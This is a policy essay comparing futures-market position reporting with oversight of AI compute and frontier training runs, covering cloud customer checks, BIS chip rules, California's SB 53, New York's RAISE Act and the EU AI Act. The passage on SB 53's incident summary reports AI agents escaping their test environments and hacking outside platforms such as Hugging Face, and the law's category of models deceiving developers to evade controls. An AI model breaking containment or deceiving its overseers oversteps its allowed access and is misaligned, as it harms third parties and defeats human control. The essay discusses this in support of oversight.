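A futures position is a quantity at one moment, while chip-hours accumulate over time, so the closest thing to an open position is a reservation. A developer that has booked 20,000 chips from April to June will have about 44 million chip-hours to use. If the developer reports the booking in March, the overseer can ask then what the chips are for, whereas a report on usage might not arrive until July, when the model is finished. Bookings belong in a confidential report because they are what a rival would most like to see.

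Differences in chip speed are easier to handle. The CFTC already converts options into equivalent futures contracts, and an overseer could convert chip-hours into floating-point operations (FLOP). Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, performs at most about 989 trillion FLOP per second on 16-bit numbers. Assuming it sustains 40 percent of that rate, one chip-hour yields about 1.4 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, and a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP takes about 70 million chip-hours. At 30 percent, the run would take about 94 million.

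### Customer checks for compute providers

Egan and Heim (2023), in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, started from a gap in export controls. The United States had restricted sales of advanced chips to China in 2022, but a Chinese company could still rent the same chips over the internet. American cloud companies had no duty to verify customers' identities before giving them access to advanced AI compute. Microsoft had already suggested that cloud providers check their customers much as banks do.

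Egan and Heim opposed banning Chinese cloud customers because they thought a ban would cost American companies business and push China to build its own supply. They also saw an advantage in renting compute over exporting chips, since a cloud provider can see how much compute each customer uses and cut off access, while a seller can't take back an exported chip or control its use.

Under Egan and Heim's scheme, checks on customers would begin above a threshold of total operations, which providers could work out from the chip-hours they bill. The government would revise the threshold regularly. Providers would keep records, look for fraud and report customers who matched the government's "high-risk" profiles. Egan and Heim expected customers to try to evade the threshold, so they wanted providers to cooperate and asked for guidance on how competitors could share information without breaking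 antitrust law. They also noted that identity checks could stop an AI system from renting chips for itself.

A wheat broker reports every client with 150 or more contracts, whether or not the client seems suspicious, and an auditor can check that it did. A compute provider that reports by profile has to judge which customers fit, so it could leave out its best customer and justify the omission afterwards. Profiles do have a privacy advantage, because the government receives fewer names. But for customers who use enough compute to train a frontier model, reporting by size would be easier to enforce and would expose few people.

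A year later, *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) set out four roles for providers: securing models and data against theft, keeping records, verifying what customers do, and enforcing rules by restricting access. It argued that providers could probably tell from billing and basic hardware data whether a customer was training a model or running a finished one, and how much compute the work took. Providers couldn't tell what data the customer was using, or whether it had run a particular safety test, without access to the customer's code and data.

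A futures broker mostly keeps records. The regulator identifies traders across firms, and the exchange or regulator punishes those who break the rules. Members of the Chicago exchange's Business Conduct Committee lost interest in punishing people they did business with, which is a reason to keep compute providers out of enforcement where possible. Cutting off a customer is the one step that only the provider can take quickly, but an overseer could make that decision and order the provider to carry it out.

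### The January 2024 proposal

In January 2021 President Trump ordered identity checks on foreign users of American cloud services, mainly to stop hackers from renting servers under false names. In October 2023 President Biden's executive order on AI added a requirement to report foreign customers who trained highly capable models. On 29 January 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that runs export controls, proposed a rule to carry out both orders.

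American providers would have had to collect and verify each foreign customer's name, address, means of payment and contact details, and make sure their foreign resellers ran similar checks. A provider that learned of a foreign customer training a large model with potential for malicious cyber activity would have had 15 days to report it to the Commerce Department.

Cloud and software companies objected to the cost of the identity checks and the risk to privacy. They also argued that criminals would pass the checks with stolen identities, while honest foreign customers would move to providers in other countries. Chicago grain traders made a similar argument about losing customers in the 1920s, and they too had an interest in overstating it. The complaint about cost was stronger, because the checks applied to every foreign customer, even one renting a single small server. The futures system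 avoids this burden by leaving small traders, such as someone holding ten wheat contracts, out of its reports. A usage threshold would have exempted small cloud customers in the same way.

The Commerce Department had not finished the rule when Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025, which removed the basis for the rule's AI reporting duty. The 2021 order on identity checks stayed in force. Biden's order had also required American developers of the most capable models to report their training to the government. But neither order required cloud providers to report American customers, so the government would have had no provider records to compare with American developers' reports. Heim and colleagues had recommended that providers also keep records on domestic customers who use compute at frontier levels.

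### The November 2026 chip rule

The government's next attempt worked through the chips instead of the cloud service. BIS had held since 2009 that supplying computing capacity over a network was not an export, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). So American controls applied to shipping chips to a Malaysian data centre but not to renting them to a company in Shanghai. A bill that has passed the House of Representatives would let BIS regulate remote access directly, according to Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs*.

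BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires a licence to supply advanced chips to a data centre if the supplier knows that the data centre will provide a "significant volume" of computing power to companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in Macau or a country under an American arms embargo. More than 20 countries, including China, are on the embargo list, according to Johnson's *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (2026). If a data centre takes on such customers after it has the chips, its owner or operator needs the licence. Those that already served such customers have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get one.

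The threshold is 12 million units of total processing performance, which is a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each number. An H100 scores about 15,800, so about 760 of them reach the threshold. At 40 percent of peak speed, that many chips would need more than ten years to perform 10²⁶ FLOP. The threshold therefore covers projects far smaller than a frontier training run.

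#### Who has to know what

BIS requires data centres, chip exporters and foreign chip factories to investigate their customers, including who owns or controls them directly or indirectly. Under American export law, a company also "knows" a fact if it was aware of a high probability that it was true, or deliberately avoided finding out. Without these rules, a data centre could avoid a duty that depends on knowledge by asking few questions. A wheat broker's duty depends only on the number of contracts, so the broker can't avoid it this way.

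The ownership test is older than the rule. In May 2026 guidance, BIS (2026) said that an exporter still needed a licence for chips meant for a company whose ultimate parent had its headquarters in Macau or an embargoed country. The test resembles the CFTC's common-control rule for futures, but it establishes which country a customer belongs to rather than whether several accounts belong to the same trader.

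The rule does add up some compute that an operator might otherwise count separately. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the threshold applies to a single data centre or to "linked" ones, meaning sites networked to share work and copy data as a unified whole. Training one model across several sites would require a fast connection of roughly this kind, so the test is well suited to large training runs. But if a Chinese company rented 700 H100s from each of ten unconnected operators, each operator would be below the threshold, even though together they would supply 7,000 chips. That arrangement would work poorly for training one large model but would be adequate for running thousands of copies of a finished one.

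Commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose what a shopper or social media user sees, are also exempt. An operator relying on this exemption needs to know what the customer does with the chips, and will often depend on the customer's word. The CFTC had the same difficulty with the oil trader it reclassified in 2008.

#### What reaches the government

Most of what BIS learns will come from licence applications, which it will judge case by case. A data centre with no customers from the listed countries doesn't need a licence, so the rule doesn't produce a regular list of who uses how much compute.

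A separate part of the rule is closer to position reporting. It requires licences for advanced chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a higher risk of diversion. Companies based in the United States are exempt as long as monthly reports are filed (Stan, 2026, *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*). Morrison Foerster specifies that the party exporting or transferring the chips files the reports. BIS should therefore receive a monthly record, by company, of where some American firms' chips go abroad, but not of how much anyone uses them.

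The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 keeps these reports confidential unless the Secretary of Commerce decides that releasing them is in the national interest. As with futures positions, a congressional committee can demand the information, but it may not release confidential material unless its full membership decides that secrecy would be against the national interest. Under that rule, a senator's office could not properly have posted the oil data on the senator's website on its own initiative, as one did in 2011.

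BIS's penalties range from refusing future chips to banning all American exports to a company. Losing access to Nvidia chips could ruin a data centre built around them, so deterrence depends on whether officials can detect violations in other countries. In the 1920s, a drastic penalty achieved little because nobody expected it to be imposed. American officials already suspect the Singapore company Megaspeed of passing Nvidia chips to China, and Johnson cites reports of $12 billion in deals between Megaspeed and Nvidia. A seller has little commercial reason to investigate a customer of that size.

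An earlier BIS rule, *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), published in January, relies even more heavily on the customer. Permission to sell certain chips to China depends partly on the Chinese buyer checking its own customers to prevent unauthorised remote access. American officials will have trouble confirming that the buyer does this.

### One project, three clouds and a reseller

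Suppose a country requires every compute provider to report any customer that uses 20 million chip-hours in 90 days, the output of about 9,300 chips running without a break. A developer needs 64 million. It divides the work among four suppliers, one of which is a reseller that rents its chips from Cloud A:

| Supplier | Name on the account | Chip-hours | What the overseer receives |
|---|---|---|---|
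| Cloud A | The developer | 18 million | Nothing |
| Cloud B | A subsidiary | 18 million | Nothing |
| Cloud C | A contractor working for the developer | 16 million | Nothing |
| Reseller | A second subsidiary | 12 million | Cloud A's report on the reseller, which used 30 million for all its customers |

The 64 million chip-hours would produce about 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The developer would probably not train one model across all four suppliers, because the chips in a training run have to exchange results constantly and connections between rival clouds are slow. It could use Cloud A to train the model, Cloud B to generate training data, Cloud C to refine it and the reseller for experiments. Each job would look ordinary to the company supplying the chips.

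In the earlier wheat example, a speculator avoided every report by holding 140 contracts at each of three brokers. The remedies for the developer's version are much the same:

- **Ultimate parent.** If every provider recorded each large customer's ultimate parent, as the November rule already requires some of them to investigate, the overseer could connect the two subsidiaries to the developer.
- **Direction of the work.** The contractor has a different owner, so the ownership record wouldn't reveal the connection. Form 40 asks who actually directs an account's trading. The equivalent questions for compute are who can give the contractor instructions, who pays its bills, and who will own the model's internal settings, called weights, when the work is done.
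- **The reseller's customers.** A reseller would have to report its own large customers, as a broker with an omnibus account does, since Cloud A sees only one account.
- **Movement of the model.** Refining the model at Cloud C means copying its weights there from Cloud A. Providers might notice a transfer of that size, though developers also move large files for ordinary reasons, so it would only be a clue.

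The overseer can combine a developer's records across suppliers only if each supplier reports something. If suppliers report only customers who use at least 20 million chip-hours, a developer can hide 64 million by splitting them among four suppliers. Suppliers could instead identify customers at 2 million, with the overseer still asking about projects only at 20 million. The developer would then need at least 33 suppliers to stay hidden, and most companies would find negotiating with that many and securing their data at each far more trouble than filing a report.

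A lower identification level would add paperwork for smaller customers, but it would still leave out students, most universities and nearly all small businesses, because a company using 2 million chip-hours in 90 days has more than 900 chips running constantly.

To check the providers themselves, the overseer needs a rough substitute for open interest. A cloud with 100,000 chips can supply at most 216 million chip-hours in 90 days. If its reported customers account for 90 million and small customers for 40 million, the remaining 86 million may be idle capacity, the provider's own work or a customer it didn't report. Data on chip sales and electricity use would help narrow this down. The calculation can reveal a large omission but not a developer that divided its work as in the table, because every chip-hour there appears in some provider's ordinary sales.

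### Providers that own part of the customer

In the earlier model of a platform's incentives, a broker hides a client when the fees it might lose exceed the fine it expects. A compute provider that owns shares in its customer also has to consider how a report might affect their value.

The largest cloud providers have become investors in the developers they might have to report on. After OpenAI's restructuring in October 2025, Microsoft held about 27 percent of the company, a stake then worth about $135 billion, and OpenAI agreed to buy another $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services. In November 2025 Microsoft said it would invest up to $5 billion in Anthropic, which committed to buying $30 billion of computing from Microsoft. Amazon had invested $8 billion in Anthropic by late 2024 and was its main cloud provider. These figures change with each round of investment.

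If reporting a project led an overseer to delay it, and the delay reduced the developer's value by 1 percent, the provider would lose $1.35 billion on its $135 billion stake, even if the developer never considered leaving. If the chance of getting caught were one in ten, only a fine above $13.5 billion would make honest reporting cheaper than concealing the project. Binance's entire settlement, including the criminal case, came to $4.3 billion. This calculation is illustrative and is not evidence that any company has hidden anything.

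Owning a stake in a developer can also give an investor a reason to report, because the investor loses money if the developer causes a disaster. In this example, suppose an accident would halve the developer's value, costing the provider $67.5 billion. Reporting would then pay for itself if it reduced the chance of an accident by two percentage points. It is hard to know whether executives believe that a report makes an accident less likely, and the cost of a delay is much easier to see in a quarterly budget than a lower risk of an accident.

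Confidentiality reduces a provider's incentive to conceal compute use more than a larger fine would. If only the overseer learns how much compute a developer is using, investors have no reason to revise the company's value, and the provider loses nothing until the overseer acts. A public report that named the company would always give the provider a reason to conceal the usage, even when the project was harmless.

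### Developers that own the chips

Some of the largest users don't rent their compute. Google trains its models in its own data centres, largely on chips it designs itself. xAI built a data centre in Memphis that had about 200,000 chips by 2025. Running constantly, those chips could supply 432 million chip-hours in 90 days, more than 21 times the invented reporting level, and no outside provider would see any of it.

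Egan and Heim left open whether customer checks should cover companies' internal compute, but Heim and colleagues argued that a developer should not be able to avoid the rules by classifying its compute use as internal. Futures rules offer a precedent by requiring clearing members to report their own large positions alongside their clients'. A member that leaves out its own trades risks filing a report that contradicts the exchange's daily figures.

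A developer with its own data centre would similarly report on itself, but no exchange would have records that could contradict its report. The nearest substitutes are the companies that supplied the chips, built the site or sell it electricity. Their combined records could show how many chips the developer has and roughly how heavily it uses them, which would make it difficult to hide an entire data centre. To find out whether the developer was training one model or ten, the overseer would also need the developer's own records and inspectors able to test them.

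### Futures on the price of compute

In 2026 exchanges announced plans to trade compute like a commodity. Gupta reports in *AI compute has a governance problem* that on 12 May CME Group announced a partnership with the data firm Silicon Data to offer compute futures. Two other regulated exchanges announced competing products. *The GPU compute index race begins* (Wong and Graham, 2026) describes exchanges partnering with new companies that publish price indexes for GPUs.

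CME planned two contracts, one for Nvidia's H100 chip and one for its newer B200. Each would track the cost of renting one chip for a month, using a daily index that Silicon Data compiles from cloud companies, data centres and private rentals, according to 金融界's *两款算力期货，10月5日挂牌* (2026), a Chinese financial report. Dina (2026), in *Nvidia GPU rentals become a tradable commodity on 5 October*, said the listing, due that day, would give compute its first public reference price. The contracts still needed CFTC approval, which CME was not going to get in time for an early October launch, according to Campbell's *Wall Street's GPU Futures Push Stalls at the CFTC*.

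If the contracts trade, the CFTC's large-trader reports will cover them. But those reports would identify traders exposed to the price of compute, who may not be using any. A bank betting on higher rents could hold thousands of contracts without renting any chips, while a developer with a three-year fixed-price lease could use enormous amounts of compute and hold no contracts. A compute provider would probably sell contracts to protect itself against falling rents, so its position might grow as more of its chips sat idle.

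The contracts would also be so small that the ordinary reporting level would be very low in dollar terms. A month is about 720 hours, so at an invented price of $3 an hour, one contract would be worth $2,160. A trader would then reach the default level of 25 contracts, which applies to commodities without a level of their own, with about $54,000 of exposure, compared with about $4.4 million for wheat. A developer hedging the rent on 10,000 chips for a year would hold 120,000 contracts. The CFTC would probably need to set a higher level for these contracts.

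The confidential reports could still occasionally help an AI overseer. A developer that suddenly bought futures for next spring might be planning a large project, and Form 40 would state its line of business. The CFTC is allowed to pass such information to another federal agency. The reports could also help catch manipulation, since a provider that supplies prices to the index might hold futures whose value depends on it. But the CFTC would be looking for distorted prices, and a developer that pays the market rate to train a dangerous model doesn't distort them.

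### Public totals of compute

Outsiders already estimate how much compute exists. Epoch AI, a research group, tracks large clusters of chips using company announcements, news reports and other public records. A 2025 paper by researchers at Epoch AI and elsewhere examined 500 AI supercomputers and found about 75 percent of their computing performance in the United States and 15 percent in China. The researchers estimated that their list covered only 10 to 20 percent of the world total, so the shares could change considerably if the missing systems were included.

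A government that collected confidential reports could publish better national totals. The number of chips would add the least to what outsiders can already find, because satellite images can show new data centres and chip companies publish their sales. How people use the chips is much harder to see from outside. An overseer could publish the shares of chip-hours used for training, for running finished models, and by companies based abroad. Heim and colleagues also suggest using provider records to study national trends in compute use and its environmental effects.

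Because there are few frontier developers, these totals could reveal what one of them is doing even when each table looks safe on its own. Suppose five developers use 120, 90, 50, 30 and 10 million chip-hours for training in one quarter, and the government publishes the total of 300 million. The company that used 90 million can subtract its own use and learn that the largest used at most 210 million, which is too far above the true figure to be useful. The next quarter, the largest developer begins a major run and its use rises to 260 million, while the others don't change. The published total rises to 440 million. Each rival knows that its own use was flat, and if the smaller companies seem too poor to have added 140 million chip-hours, the two largest rivals can guess who did. At the earlier conversion rate, the increase is about 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP, which strongly suggests that a new model is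 coming.

Futures regulators face pressure to publish quickly because farmers hedging on Friday need to know what positions traders held on Tuesday. Few people need to know how many chip-hours AI developers used last week. An annual total published six months after the year ends would serve most research and policy purposes, and by then most of the models involved would have been released or abandoned.

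The public would also benefit from a figure showing how complete the confidential reports are. The CFTC's tables show how much of each market the reporting firms cover. An AI overseer could publish the chip-hours that providers and developers report as a share of the most that the country's known chips could have supplied. If that share fell from 80 percent one year to 45 percent the next, readers would know, without learning any company's name, that something had gone wrong, such as a jump in idle chips, a new group of users outside the rules or a provider that had stopped reporting.

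## Reporting training runs

Compute records show little about which models a developer is training or what the finished models can do. Developers know both, so since 2023 lawmakers have written rules for developers as well as for their suppliers. Most of these rules use the size of a training run to decide who must report, but few require a report on the run itself.

### Seven sets of rules

In the table, red-team tests are attempts by testers to make a model do something harmful.

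| Rules | Who reports | What, and when | To whom | What becomes public, and in whose name |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US executive order, October 2023 (revoked January 2025) | Developers of models above 10²⁶ operations | Training activities, holders of the weights and red-team results, on a continuing basis | Federal government | Nothing required |
| US proposal, September 2024 (never adopted) | The same developers, and owners of very large computing clusters | Each quarter's activities, and those planned for the next six months | Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) | Nothing required |
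| California's SB 53, since January 2026 | Developers of models above 10²⁶ operations, with extra duties for those with over $500 million in revenue | Serious incidents within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are at risk; summaries of risks from internal use, normally every three months | Office of Emergency Services | Safety frameworks and model reports, by company; a yearly incident summary without names |
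| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Much the same developers | Registration; serious incidents within 72 hours | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | Safety frameworks and model reports, by company |
| Illinois's SB 315, from January 2027 | Large frontier developers | Incidents; an independent audit every year from 2028 | State officials | Safety frameworks, by company |
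| EU AI Act, since August 2025 | Developers of models above 10²⁵ operations | A notice within two weeks of reaching the threshold, or of knowing that a model will reach it; serious incidents | European Commission | A list of the models, by name |
| White House Accord, September 2026 | Six companies that signed voluntarily | No regular report; five steps due by the end of January 2027 | Company boards and hired auditors | Plans for safety controls, by company |

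The two abandoned federal schemes came closest to position reporting. The 2023 order covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, or 10²³ if the training data were mainly genetic sequences (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024, *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*). The order rested on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that keeps the reported information confidential unless the President decides secrecy would harm national defence.

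BIS then proposed turning the order into a quarterly reporting requirement. Developers would have reported what they had done in the quarter and what they planned for the following six months. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, supported the plan in a comment letter, *Input on Federal AI Reporting Requirements* (Chaudhry, 2024).

The planning requirement mattered because large training runs can be short. The 2023 order made a cluster reportable at 10²⁰ operations per second, equal to about 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips. Such a cluster would complete 10²⁶ operations in about 29 days at 40 percent of its peak speed. A developer could start and finish a run between two quarterly reports, and a report on past activity would reach BIS after the model existed. BIS had not adopted the rule when President Trump revoked the order. The state laws and the Accord don't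 replace this advance notice.

### What California collects

*California Senate Bill 53* (2025) defines a frontier developer as a company that has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10²⁶ operations, including any later fine-tuning (further training that adjusts a finished model). A "large" frontier developer also had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year, counting its affiliates.

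When a frontier developer releases a new frontier model, it must publish a report giving the release date, intended uses and restrictions. Large developers must also include summaries of their tests for catastrophic risk, the results, and how much outsiders were involved. They must separately publish a safety framework describing how they assess and reduce such risks. None of these documents has to include the number of operations used to train the model.

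In California, the developer may redact trade secrets and anything whose disclosure would endanger security. It must explain the redactions and keep the full version for five years, but it doesn't have to send that version to the state. In the futures system, by contrast, the regulator receives the complete record and decides what to withhold from the public.

The state does receive two kinds of confidential filing:

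- **Incident reports.** A developer must report a "critical safety incident" to the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident threatens imminent death or serious injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police.
- **Internal-use summaries.** Large developers must summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk from models that they use inside the company, including models they haven't released. They do this every three months, or on another "reasonable schedule" that the developer chooses and communicates to the office.

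The second filing is the closest thing in American law to a report on an unreleased model, but it contains only summaries of the developer's own assessments. A futures broker, by contrast, can't choose its own schedule or decide which of a client's large positions to assess.

California also has few sources to check a developer's account against. The CFTC compares brokers' reports with the exchange's figures. Under SB 53, the other sources are employees, whom the law protects if they report dangers, and members of the public, who can report incidents. The office must review developers' reports but is not required to review the public's.

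All the confidential filings are exempt from California's public-records law. The Attorney General and the Office of Emergency Services can still share incident and employee reports with the Legislature, the Governor, other state agencies and the federal government, after considering the risks to trade secrets and security. The section that allows this doesn't require the recipients to keep the reports secret. The oil traders' names became public in 2011 after the CFTC had given them to a legislature.

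#### The yearly summary

From 1 January 2027 the office must produce an annual report with "anonymized and aggregated" information on the incidents it has reviewed. The Attorney General must do the same for employees' reports. Neither had published one by early December 2026, so nobody can yet judge how detailed the reports will be.

The first summary could be nearly empty, because SB 53 defines an incident narrowly. Theft of a model's weights or loss of control of a model counts only if it leads to death or injury. Harm from a "catastrophic risk" counts only if the event is on the scale of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. The only other incident is a model deceiving its developer to get around its controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk.

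In 2026 OpenAI's agents broke out of the environment meant to contain them and hacked Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models. *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that state officials said the incident didn't meet the reporting threshold. *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) refers to dozens of recent cases in which models escaped testing environments and exploited weaknesses on outside platforms. A summary reporting zero critical incidents for the same period could be accurate and still mislead most readers.

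The count could also fall for a purely legal reason. If the office decides that a federal reporting rule is at least as strict as California's, a developer may comply with the federal rule instead, even if that rule doesn't require reports to the state. The summary covers only incidents that the office has reviewed, so it could omit incidents reported only under the federal rule. Similarly, a published total jumped without any trading when the CFTC reclassified an oil trader in 2008.

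### The other current regimes

New York opened its registration website on 10 November 2026, and large developers must register by 1 January 2027. California does not have this modest requirement. A futures regulator first learns of a trader when a broker files a form, but California has to rely on companies to recognise that its law applies to them.

Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026) describes New York definitions of a frontier model, a large developer and a catastrophic risk that closely match California's. New York's incident reports are also exempt from public-records law. The main difference is the reporting deadline, which is 12 days shorter in New York.

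New York's fines are up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026). For the smallest company that counts as large, $1 million is 0.2 percent of annual revenue, and it is a smaller share for bigger companies. Fixed fines had the same weakness with futures brokers. The EU can fine a developer up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. New York has at least assigned some staff to enforcement. Its Attorney General announced a dedicated AI unit on 17 November, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026).

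Illinois goes further and is the first state to require independent audits by law, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). Three states collect separate reports, so no office is sure to have all of them. *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* (Narayan, 2026) proposes that states exchange their confidential reports through a platform that financial regulators already use. The Amaranth case is a reason to take the idea seriously, because each gas exchange knew only part of the fund's position.

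#### Europe's notice and list

The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American threshold. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching that point or of learning that the model will reach it. A company that plans a 10²⁶ run knows from the start that it will pass 10²⁵, so the Commission can be notified before training ends. This rule is the closest of those now in force to a report on an open futures position.

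The Commission must publish a list of these models and keep it up to date, while protecting trade secrets. The public learns the models' names but not the details in the notice. A developer can argue that its model poses no systemic risk despite its size, and the Commission can designate a smaller model that does pose systemic risk.

Most leading developers also follow a voluntary code of practice on how to meet these duties, completed in July 2025, although Meta refused to sign that year. Signatories give the Commission's AI Office a safety framework, and a report on each model before they release it in Europe. They publish shortened versions of these documents only when needed to assess or reduce the risk. They also report serious incidents within two to 15 days, depending on the harm. The code therefore separates what the regulator sees from what the public sees more clearly than California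 does.

#### The Accord's deadlines

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) signed the Accord, a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Microsoft and Amazon, which rent chips to OpenAI and Anthropic and have invested in them, are not signatories.

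*White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that the White House published the Accord's first deadlines, five in all, on 3 December. By 31 December each company is to form an internal safety team, hire an external auditor, and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027 it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and "aim" to hold a meeting of an independent board committee that reviews compliance.

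The auditors have no deadline, and none of the five steps involves sending findings to the government. The Accord could still matter, because an auditor working inside each company could later check what the company files with the states. For now, it puts people in place who will know more but have no duty to tell anyone outside.

### Totals with five companies

The CFTC can publish totals because many of its markets have hundreds of large traders. It leaves out any market with fewer than 20. In 2024 BIS expected its reporting proposal to cover no more than about 15 companies, so the CFTC's threshold would have prevented publishing totals even for the whole American industry.

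Suppose five developers account for 40, 25, 15, 12 and 8 percent of the operations used for training in a year, and a government publishes only the total. The p-percent rule measures how closely the second-largest contributor can estimate the largest. Here the second-largest developer can subtract its own 25 percent and learn that the largest used at most 75 percent. That is 35 points above the true 40, an error of 87.5 percent, so the total looks safe if the rule requires an error of at least 15 percent.

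If three developers account for 60, 35 and 5 percent of a total, the second-largest can subtract its own share and estimate the largest's at 65 percent. That estimate is only 5 percentage points too high, or 8.3 percent of the true 60, so the total fails the disclosure test.

The test assumes that the second company knows only the total and its own figure. But outsiders already estimate how much computing went into well-known models, using announcements, chip counts and training times. Suppose that public estimates of the three smaller companies in the first example are each correct to within 10 percent:

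| What the second-largest company knows | Its estimate of the largest | Largest possible error |
|---|---|---|
| The total and its own use | 75 | 87.5% |
| The same, with public estimates of the other three | Between 36.5 and 43.5 | 8.75% |

The total, which passed before, now fails. If the outside estimates were accurate only to within 20 percent, the error could reach 17.5 percent and the total would pass, but only if all three estimates were off by the full 20 percent in the same direction. The official total makes the outsiders' work more useful, because they can combine it with rough estimates for several small companies to get a good estimate for the largest.

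Training runs are easier to expose than chip-hours because there are so few of them. Suppose a government publishes a running count of all runs above 10²⁶ operations, together with their combined size:

| Date | Runs so far | Combined operations |
|---|---|---|
| January | 7 | 14 × 10²⁶ |
| July | 8 | 19 × 10²⁶ |

Anyone can subtract the first row from the second and learn that the new run used 5 × 10²⁶ operations, even without working for a rival or knowing anything about the companies' shares. The table doesn't name the developer, but readers may soon be able to identify it. If only one developer releases a new frontier model that autumn, they can match the run to the release date in that developer's public report under SB 53.

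Incident counts work similarly. If California's first summary reports one incident and newspapers have covered one, readers will connect them. A count of zero is even more revealing in one respect, because readers then know exactly what every company reported. SB 53 doesn't set a minimum number of companies or incidents for the summary. It bars only information that would compromise trade secrets, security or public safety, or that other laws prohibit, so the office will have to work out its own suppression rule.

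### What could replace a total

The government could combine several years of data, or publish only a range such as "between 10 and 20 runs". Either would protect the companies better, but readers would learn little that they couldn't find in the press. With so few developers, it makes more sense to give the regulator the details and to publish less information, but with the companies named.

Kolt and colleagues, some of whom worked at Google DeepMind, propose that who receives information should depend on what it reveals. Developers would report details of current and planned training runs, including the computing, data and training objectives, only to government. They would share test results and information about incidents, dangerous abilities and safeguards with government, independent experts and other developers. A developer would receive this shared information only if it contributed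 its own, which would give companies a reason to take part.

The two groups overlap, as Kolt and colleagues acknowledge. A method for making a model follow its developer's intentions is a safeguard, but it also makes the product better, so a company could call almost any safeguard commercially sensitive. A regulator would need to decide such cases itself.

The futures record and current laws suggest a sequence for reporting, though this is an inference and no government has adopted it in full. Before a run starts, the developer would tell the regulator its planned size, dates and location. When training ends, the regulator would receive the actual size and the complete test results. When the model is released, the public would get a summary under the company's name, covering the risks tested, the results and who did the testing. The public would learn the size of the run much later, perhaps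 as a range.

Publishing a run's size late would do the public little harm, as with national totals of chip-hours. If the largest runs keep doubling in size every six months, the largest run from two years ago would be about a sixteenth the size of the largest today, and a rival would learn little from its size. Delay doesn't help with information that stays dangerous to disclose, such as how a company protects weights it still uses.

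#### Who checks the developer

If only the regulator sees the details, the public has to trust that the details are right. Chaudhry proposed a cross-check in which developers would report the hardware they used, while chip-makers and data centres would separately report sales and chip numbers. A developer that left out a large run would then risk a mismatch between its report and theirs.

An auditor with access to a developer's records could check what those figures can't show by comparing the chips' logs with the list of reported runs, and the published test summaries with the originals. It could publish a short statement naming the company and saying whether its filings were complete, without revealing their contents.

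An auditor that the developer chooses and pays also risks losing a client, so it faces the same temptation as a futures broker. Two recent California laws address part of this problem. SB 813 sets up a framework for independent organisations that assess AI models, and AB 1405 creates a state register of AI auditors with standards for their independence. The November report to Governor Newsom proposes requiring independent testing during training, development and release. It also recommends wider incident reporting and authority to order a dangerous model shut down.

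Critics have pressed for such checks since SB 53 passed. Stanford Law School's *California's "Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act" Gap Analysis* (2026) argues that the law produces "disclosure of intentions" instead of verified compliance, and notes that an earlier bill, which Newsom vetoed, would have required audits. Defenders reply that rules should begin with information. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the conservative think tank AEI, argues that compulsory transparency is the right start because the technology changes faster than detailed rules can. The Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) describes the law as a way to gather evidence for later policies, with companies disclosing their practices and government bodies checking them.

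The two sides agree more than they appear to, because unchecked evidence is a weak basis for later policy. Not all the companies have resisted either. In August 2026, OpenAI asked California to amend SB 53 and expand its safeguards (Chen 2026, *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*).

### Problems with a fixed threshold

The reporting level for wheat covers the same amount of grain every year, but the capabilities developers can get from 10²⁶ training operations increase quickly as their methods become more efficient.

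Epoch AI has estimated that the computing needed to reach a given level of language-model performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. If that continued, a developer could match a model trained with 10²⁶ operations two years later using 1.25 × 10²⁵, which is far below the American threshold and just above the European one. Eight months after that, another developer could match it using fewer operations than either threshold.

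The threshold can still help find the newest risks, since the largest runs have grown even as the cost of reproducing old abilities has fallen. But the California legislature acknowledged in SB 53 that models behind the frontier might also become dangerous and require further laws.

Distillation, in which a developer trains a smaller "student" model on the outputs of a larger "teacher", creates a different gap. Suppose a company uses 3 × 10²⁶ operations to train a teacher, keeps it for internal use, and sells a student that took 3 × 10²⁵. The company owes no public report on the teacher because it hasn't released it. It may not owe one on the student either, since the student is below the threshold, unless officials treat the student as a modified version of the teacher. A large developer would still have to file its confidential summaries on the teacher. The EU's text addresses part of this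 problem by counting the computing used to generate artificial training data.

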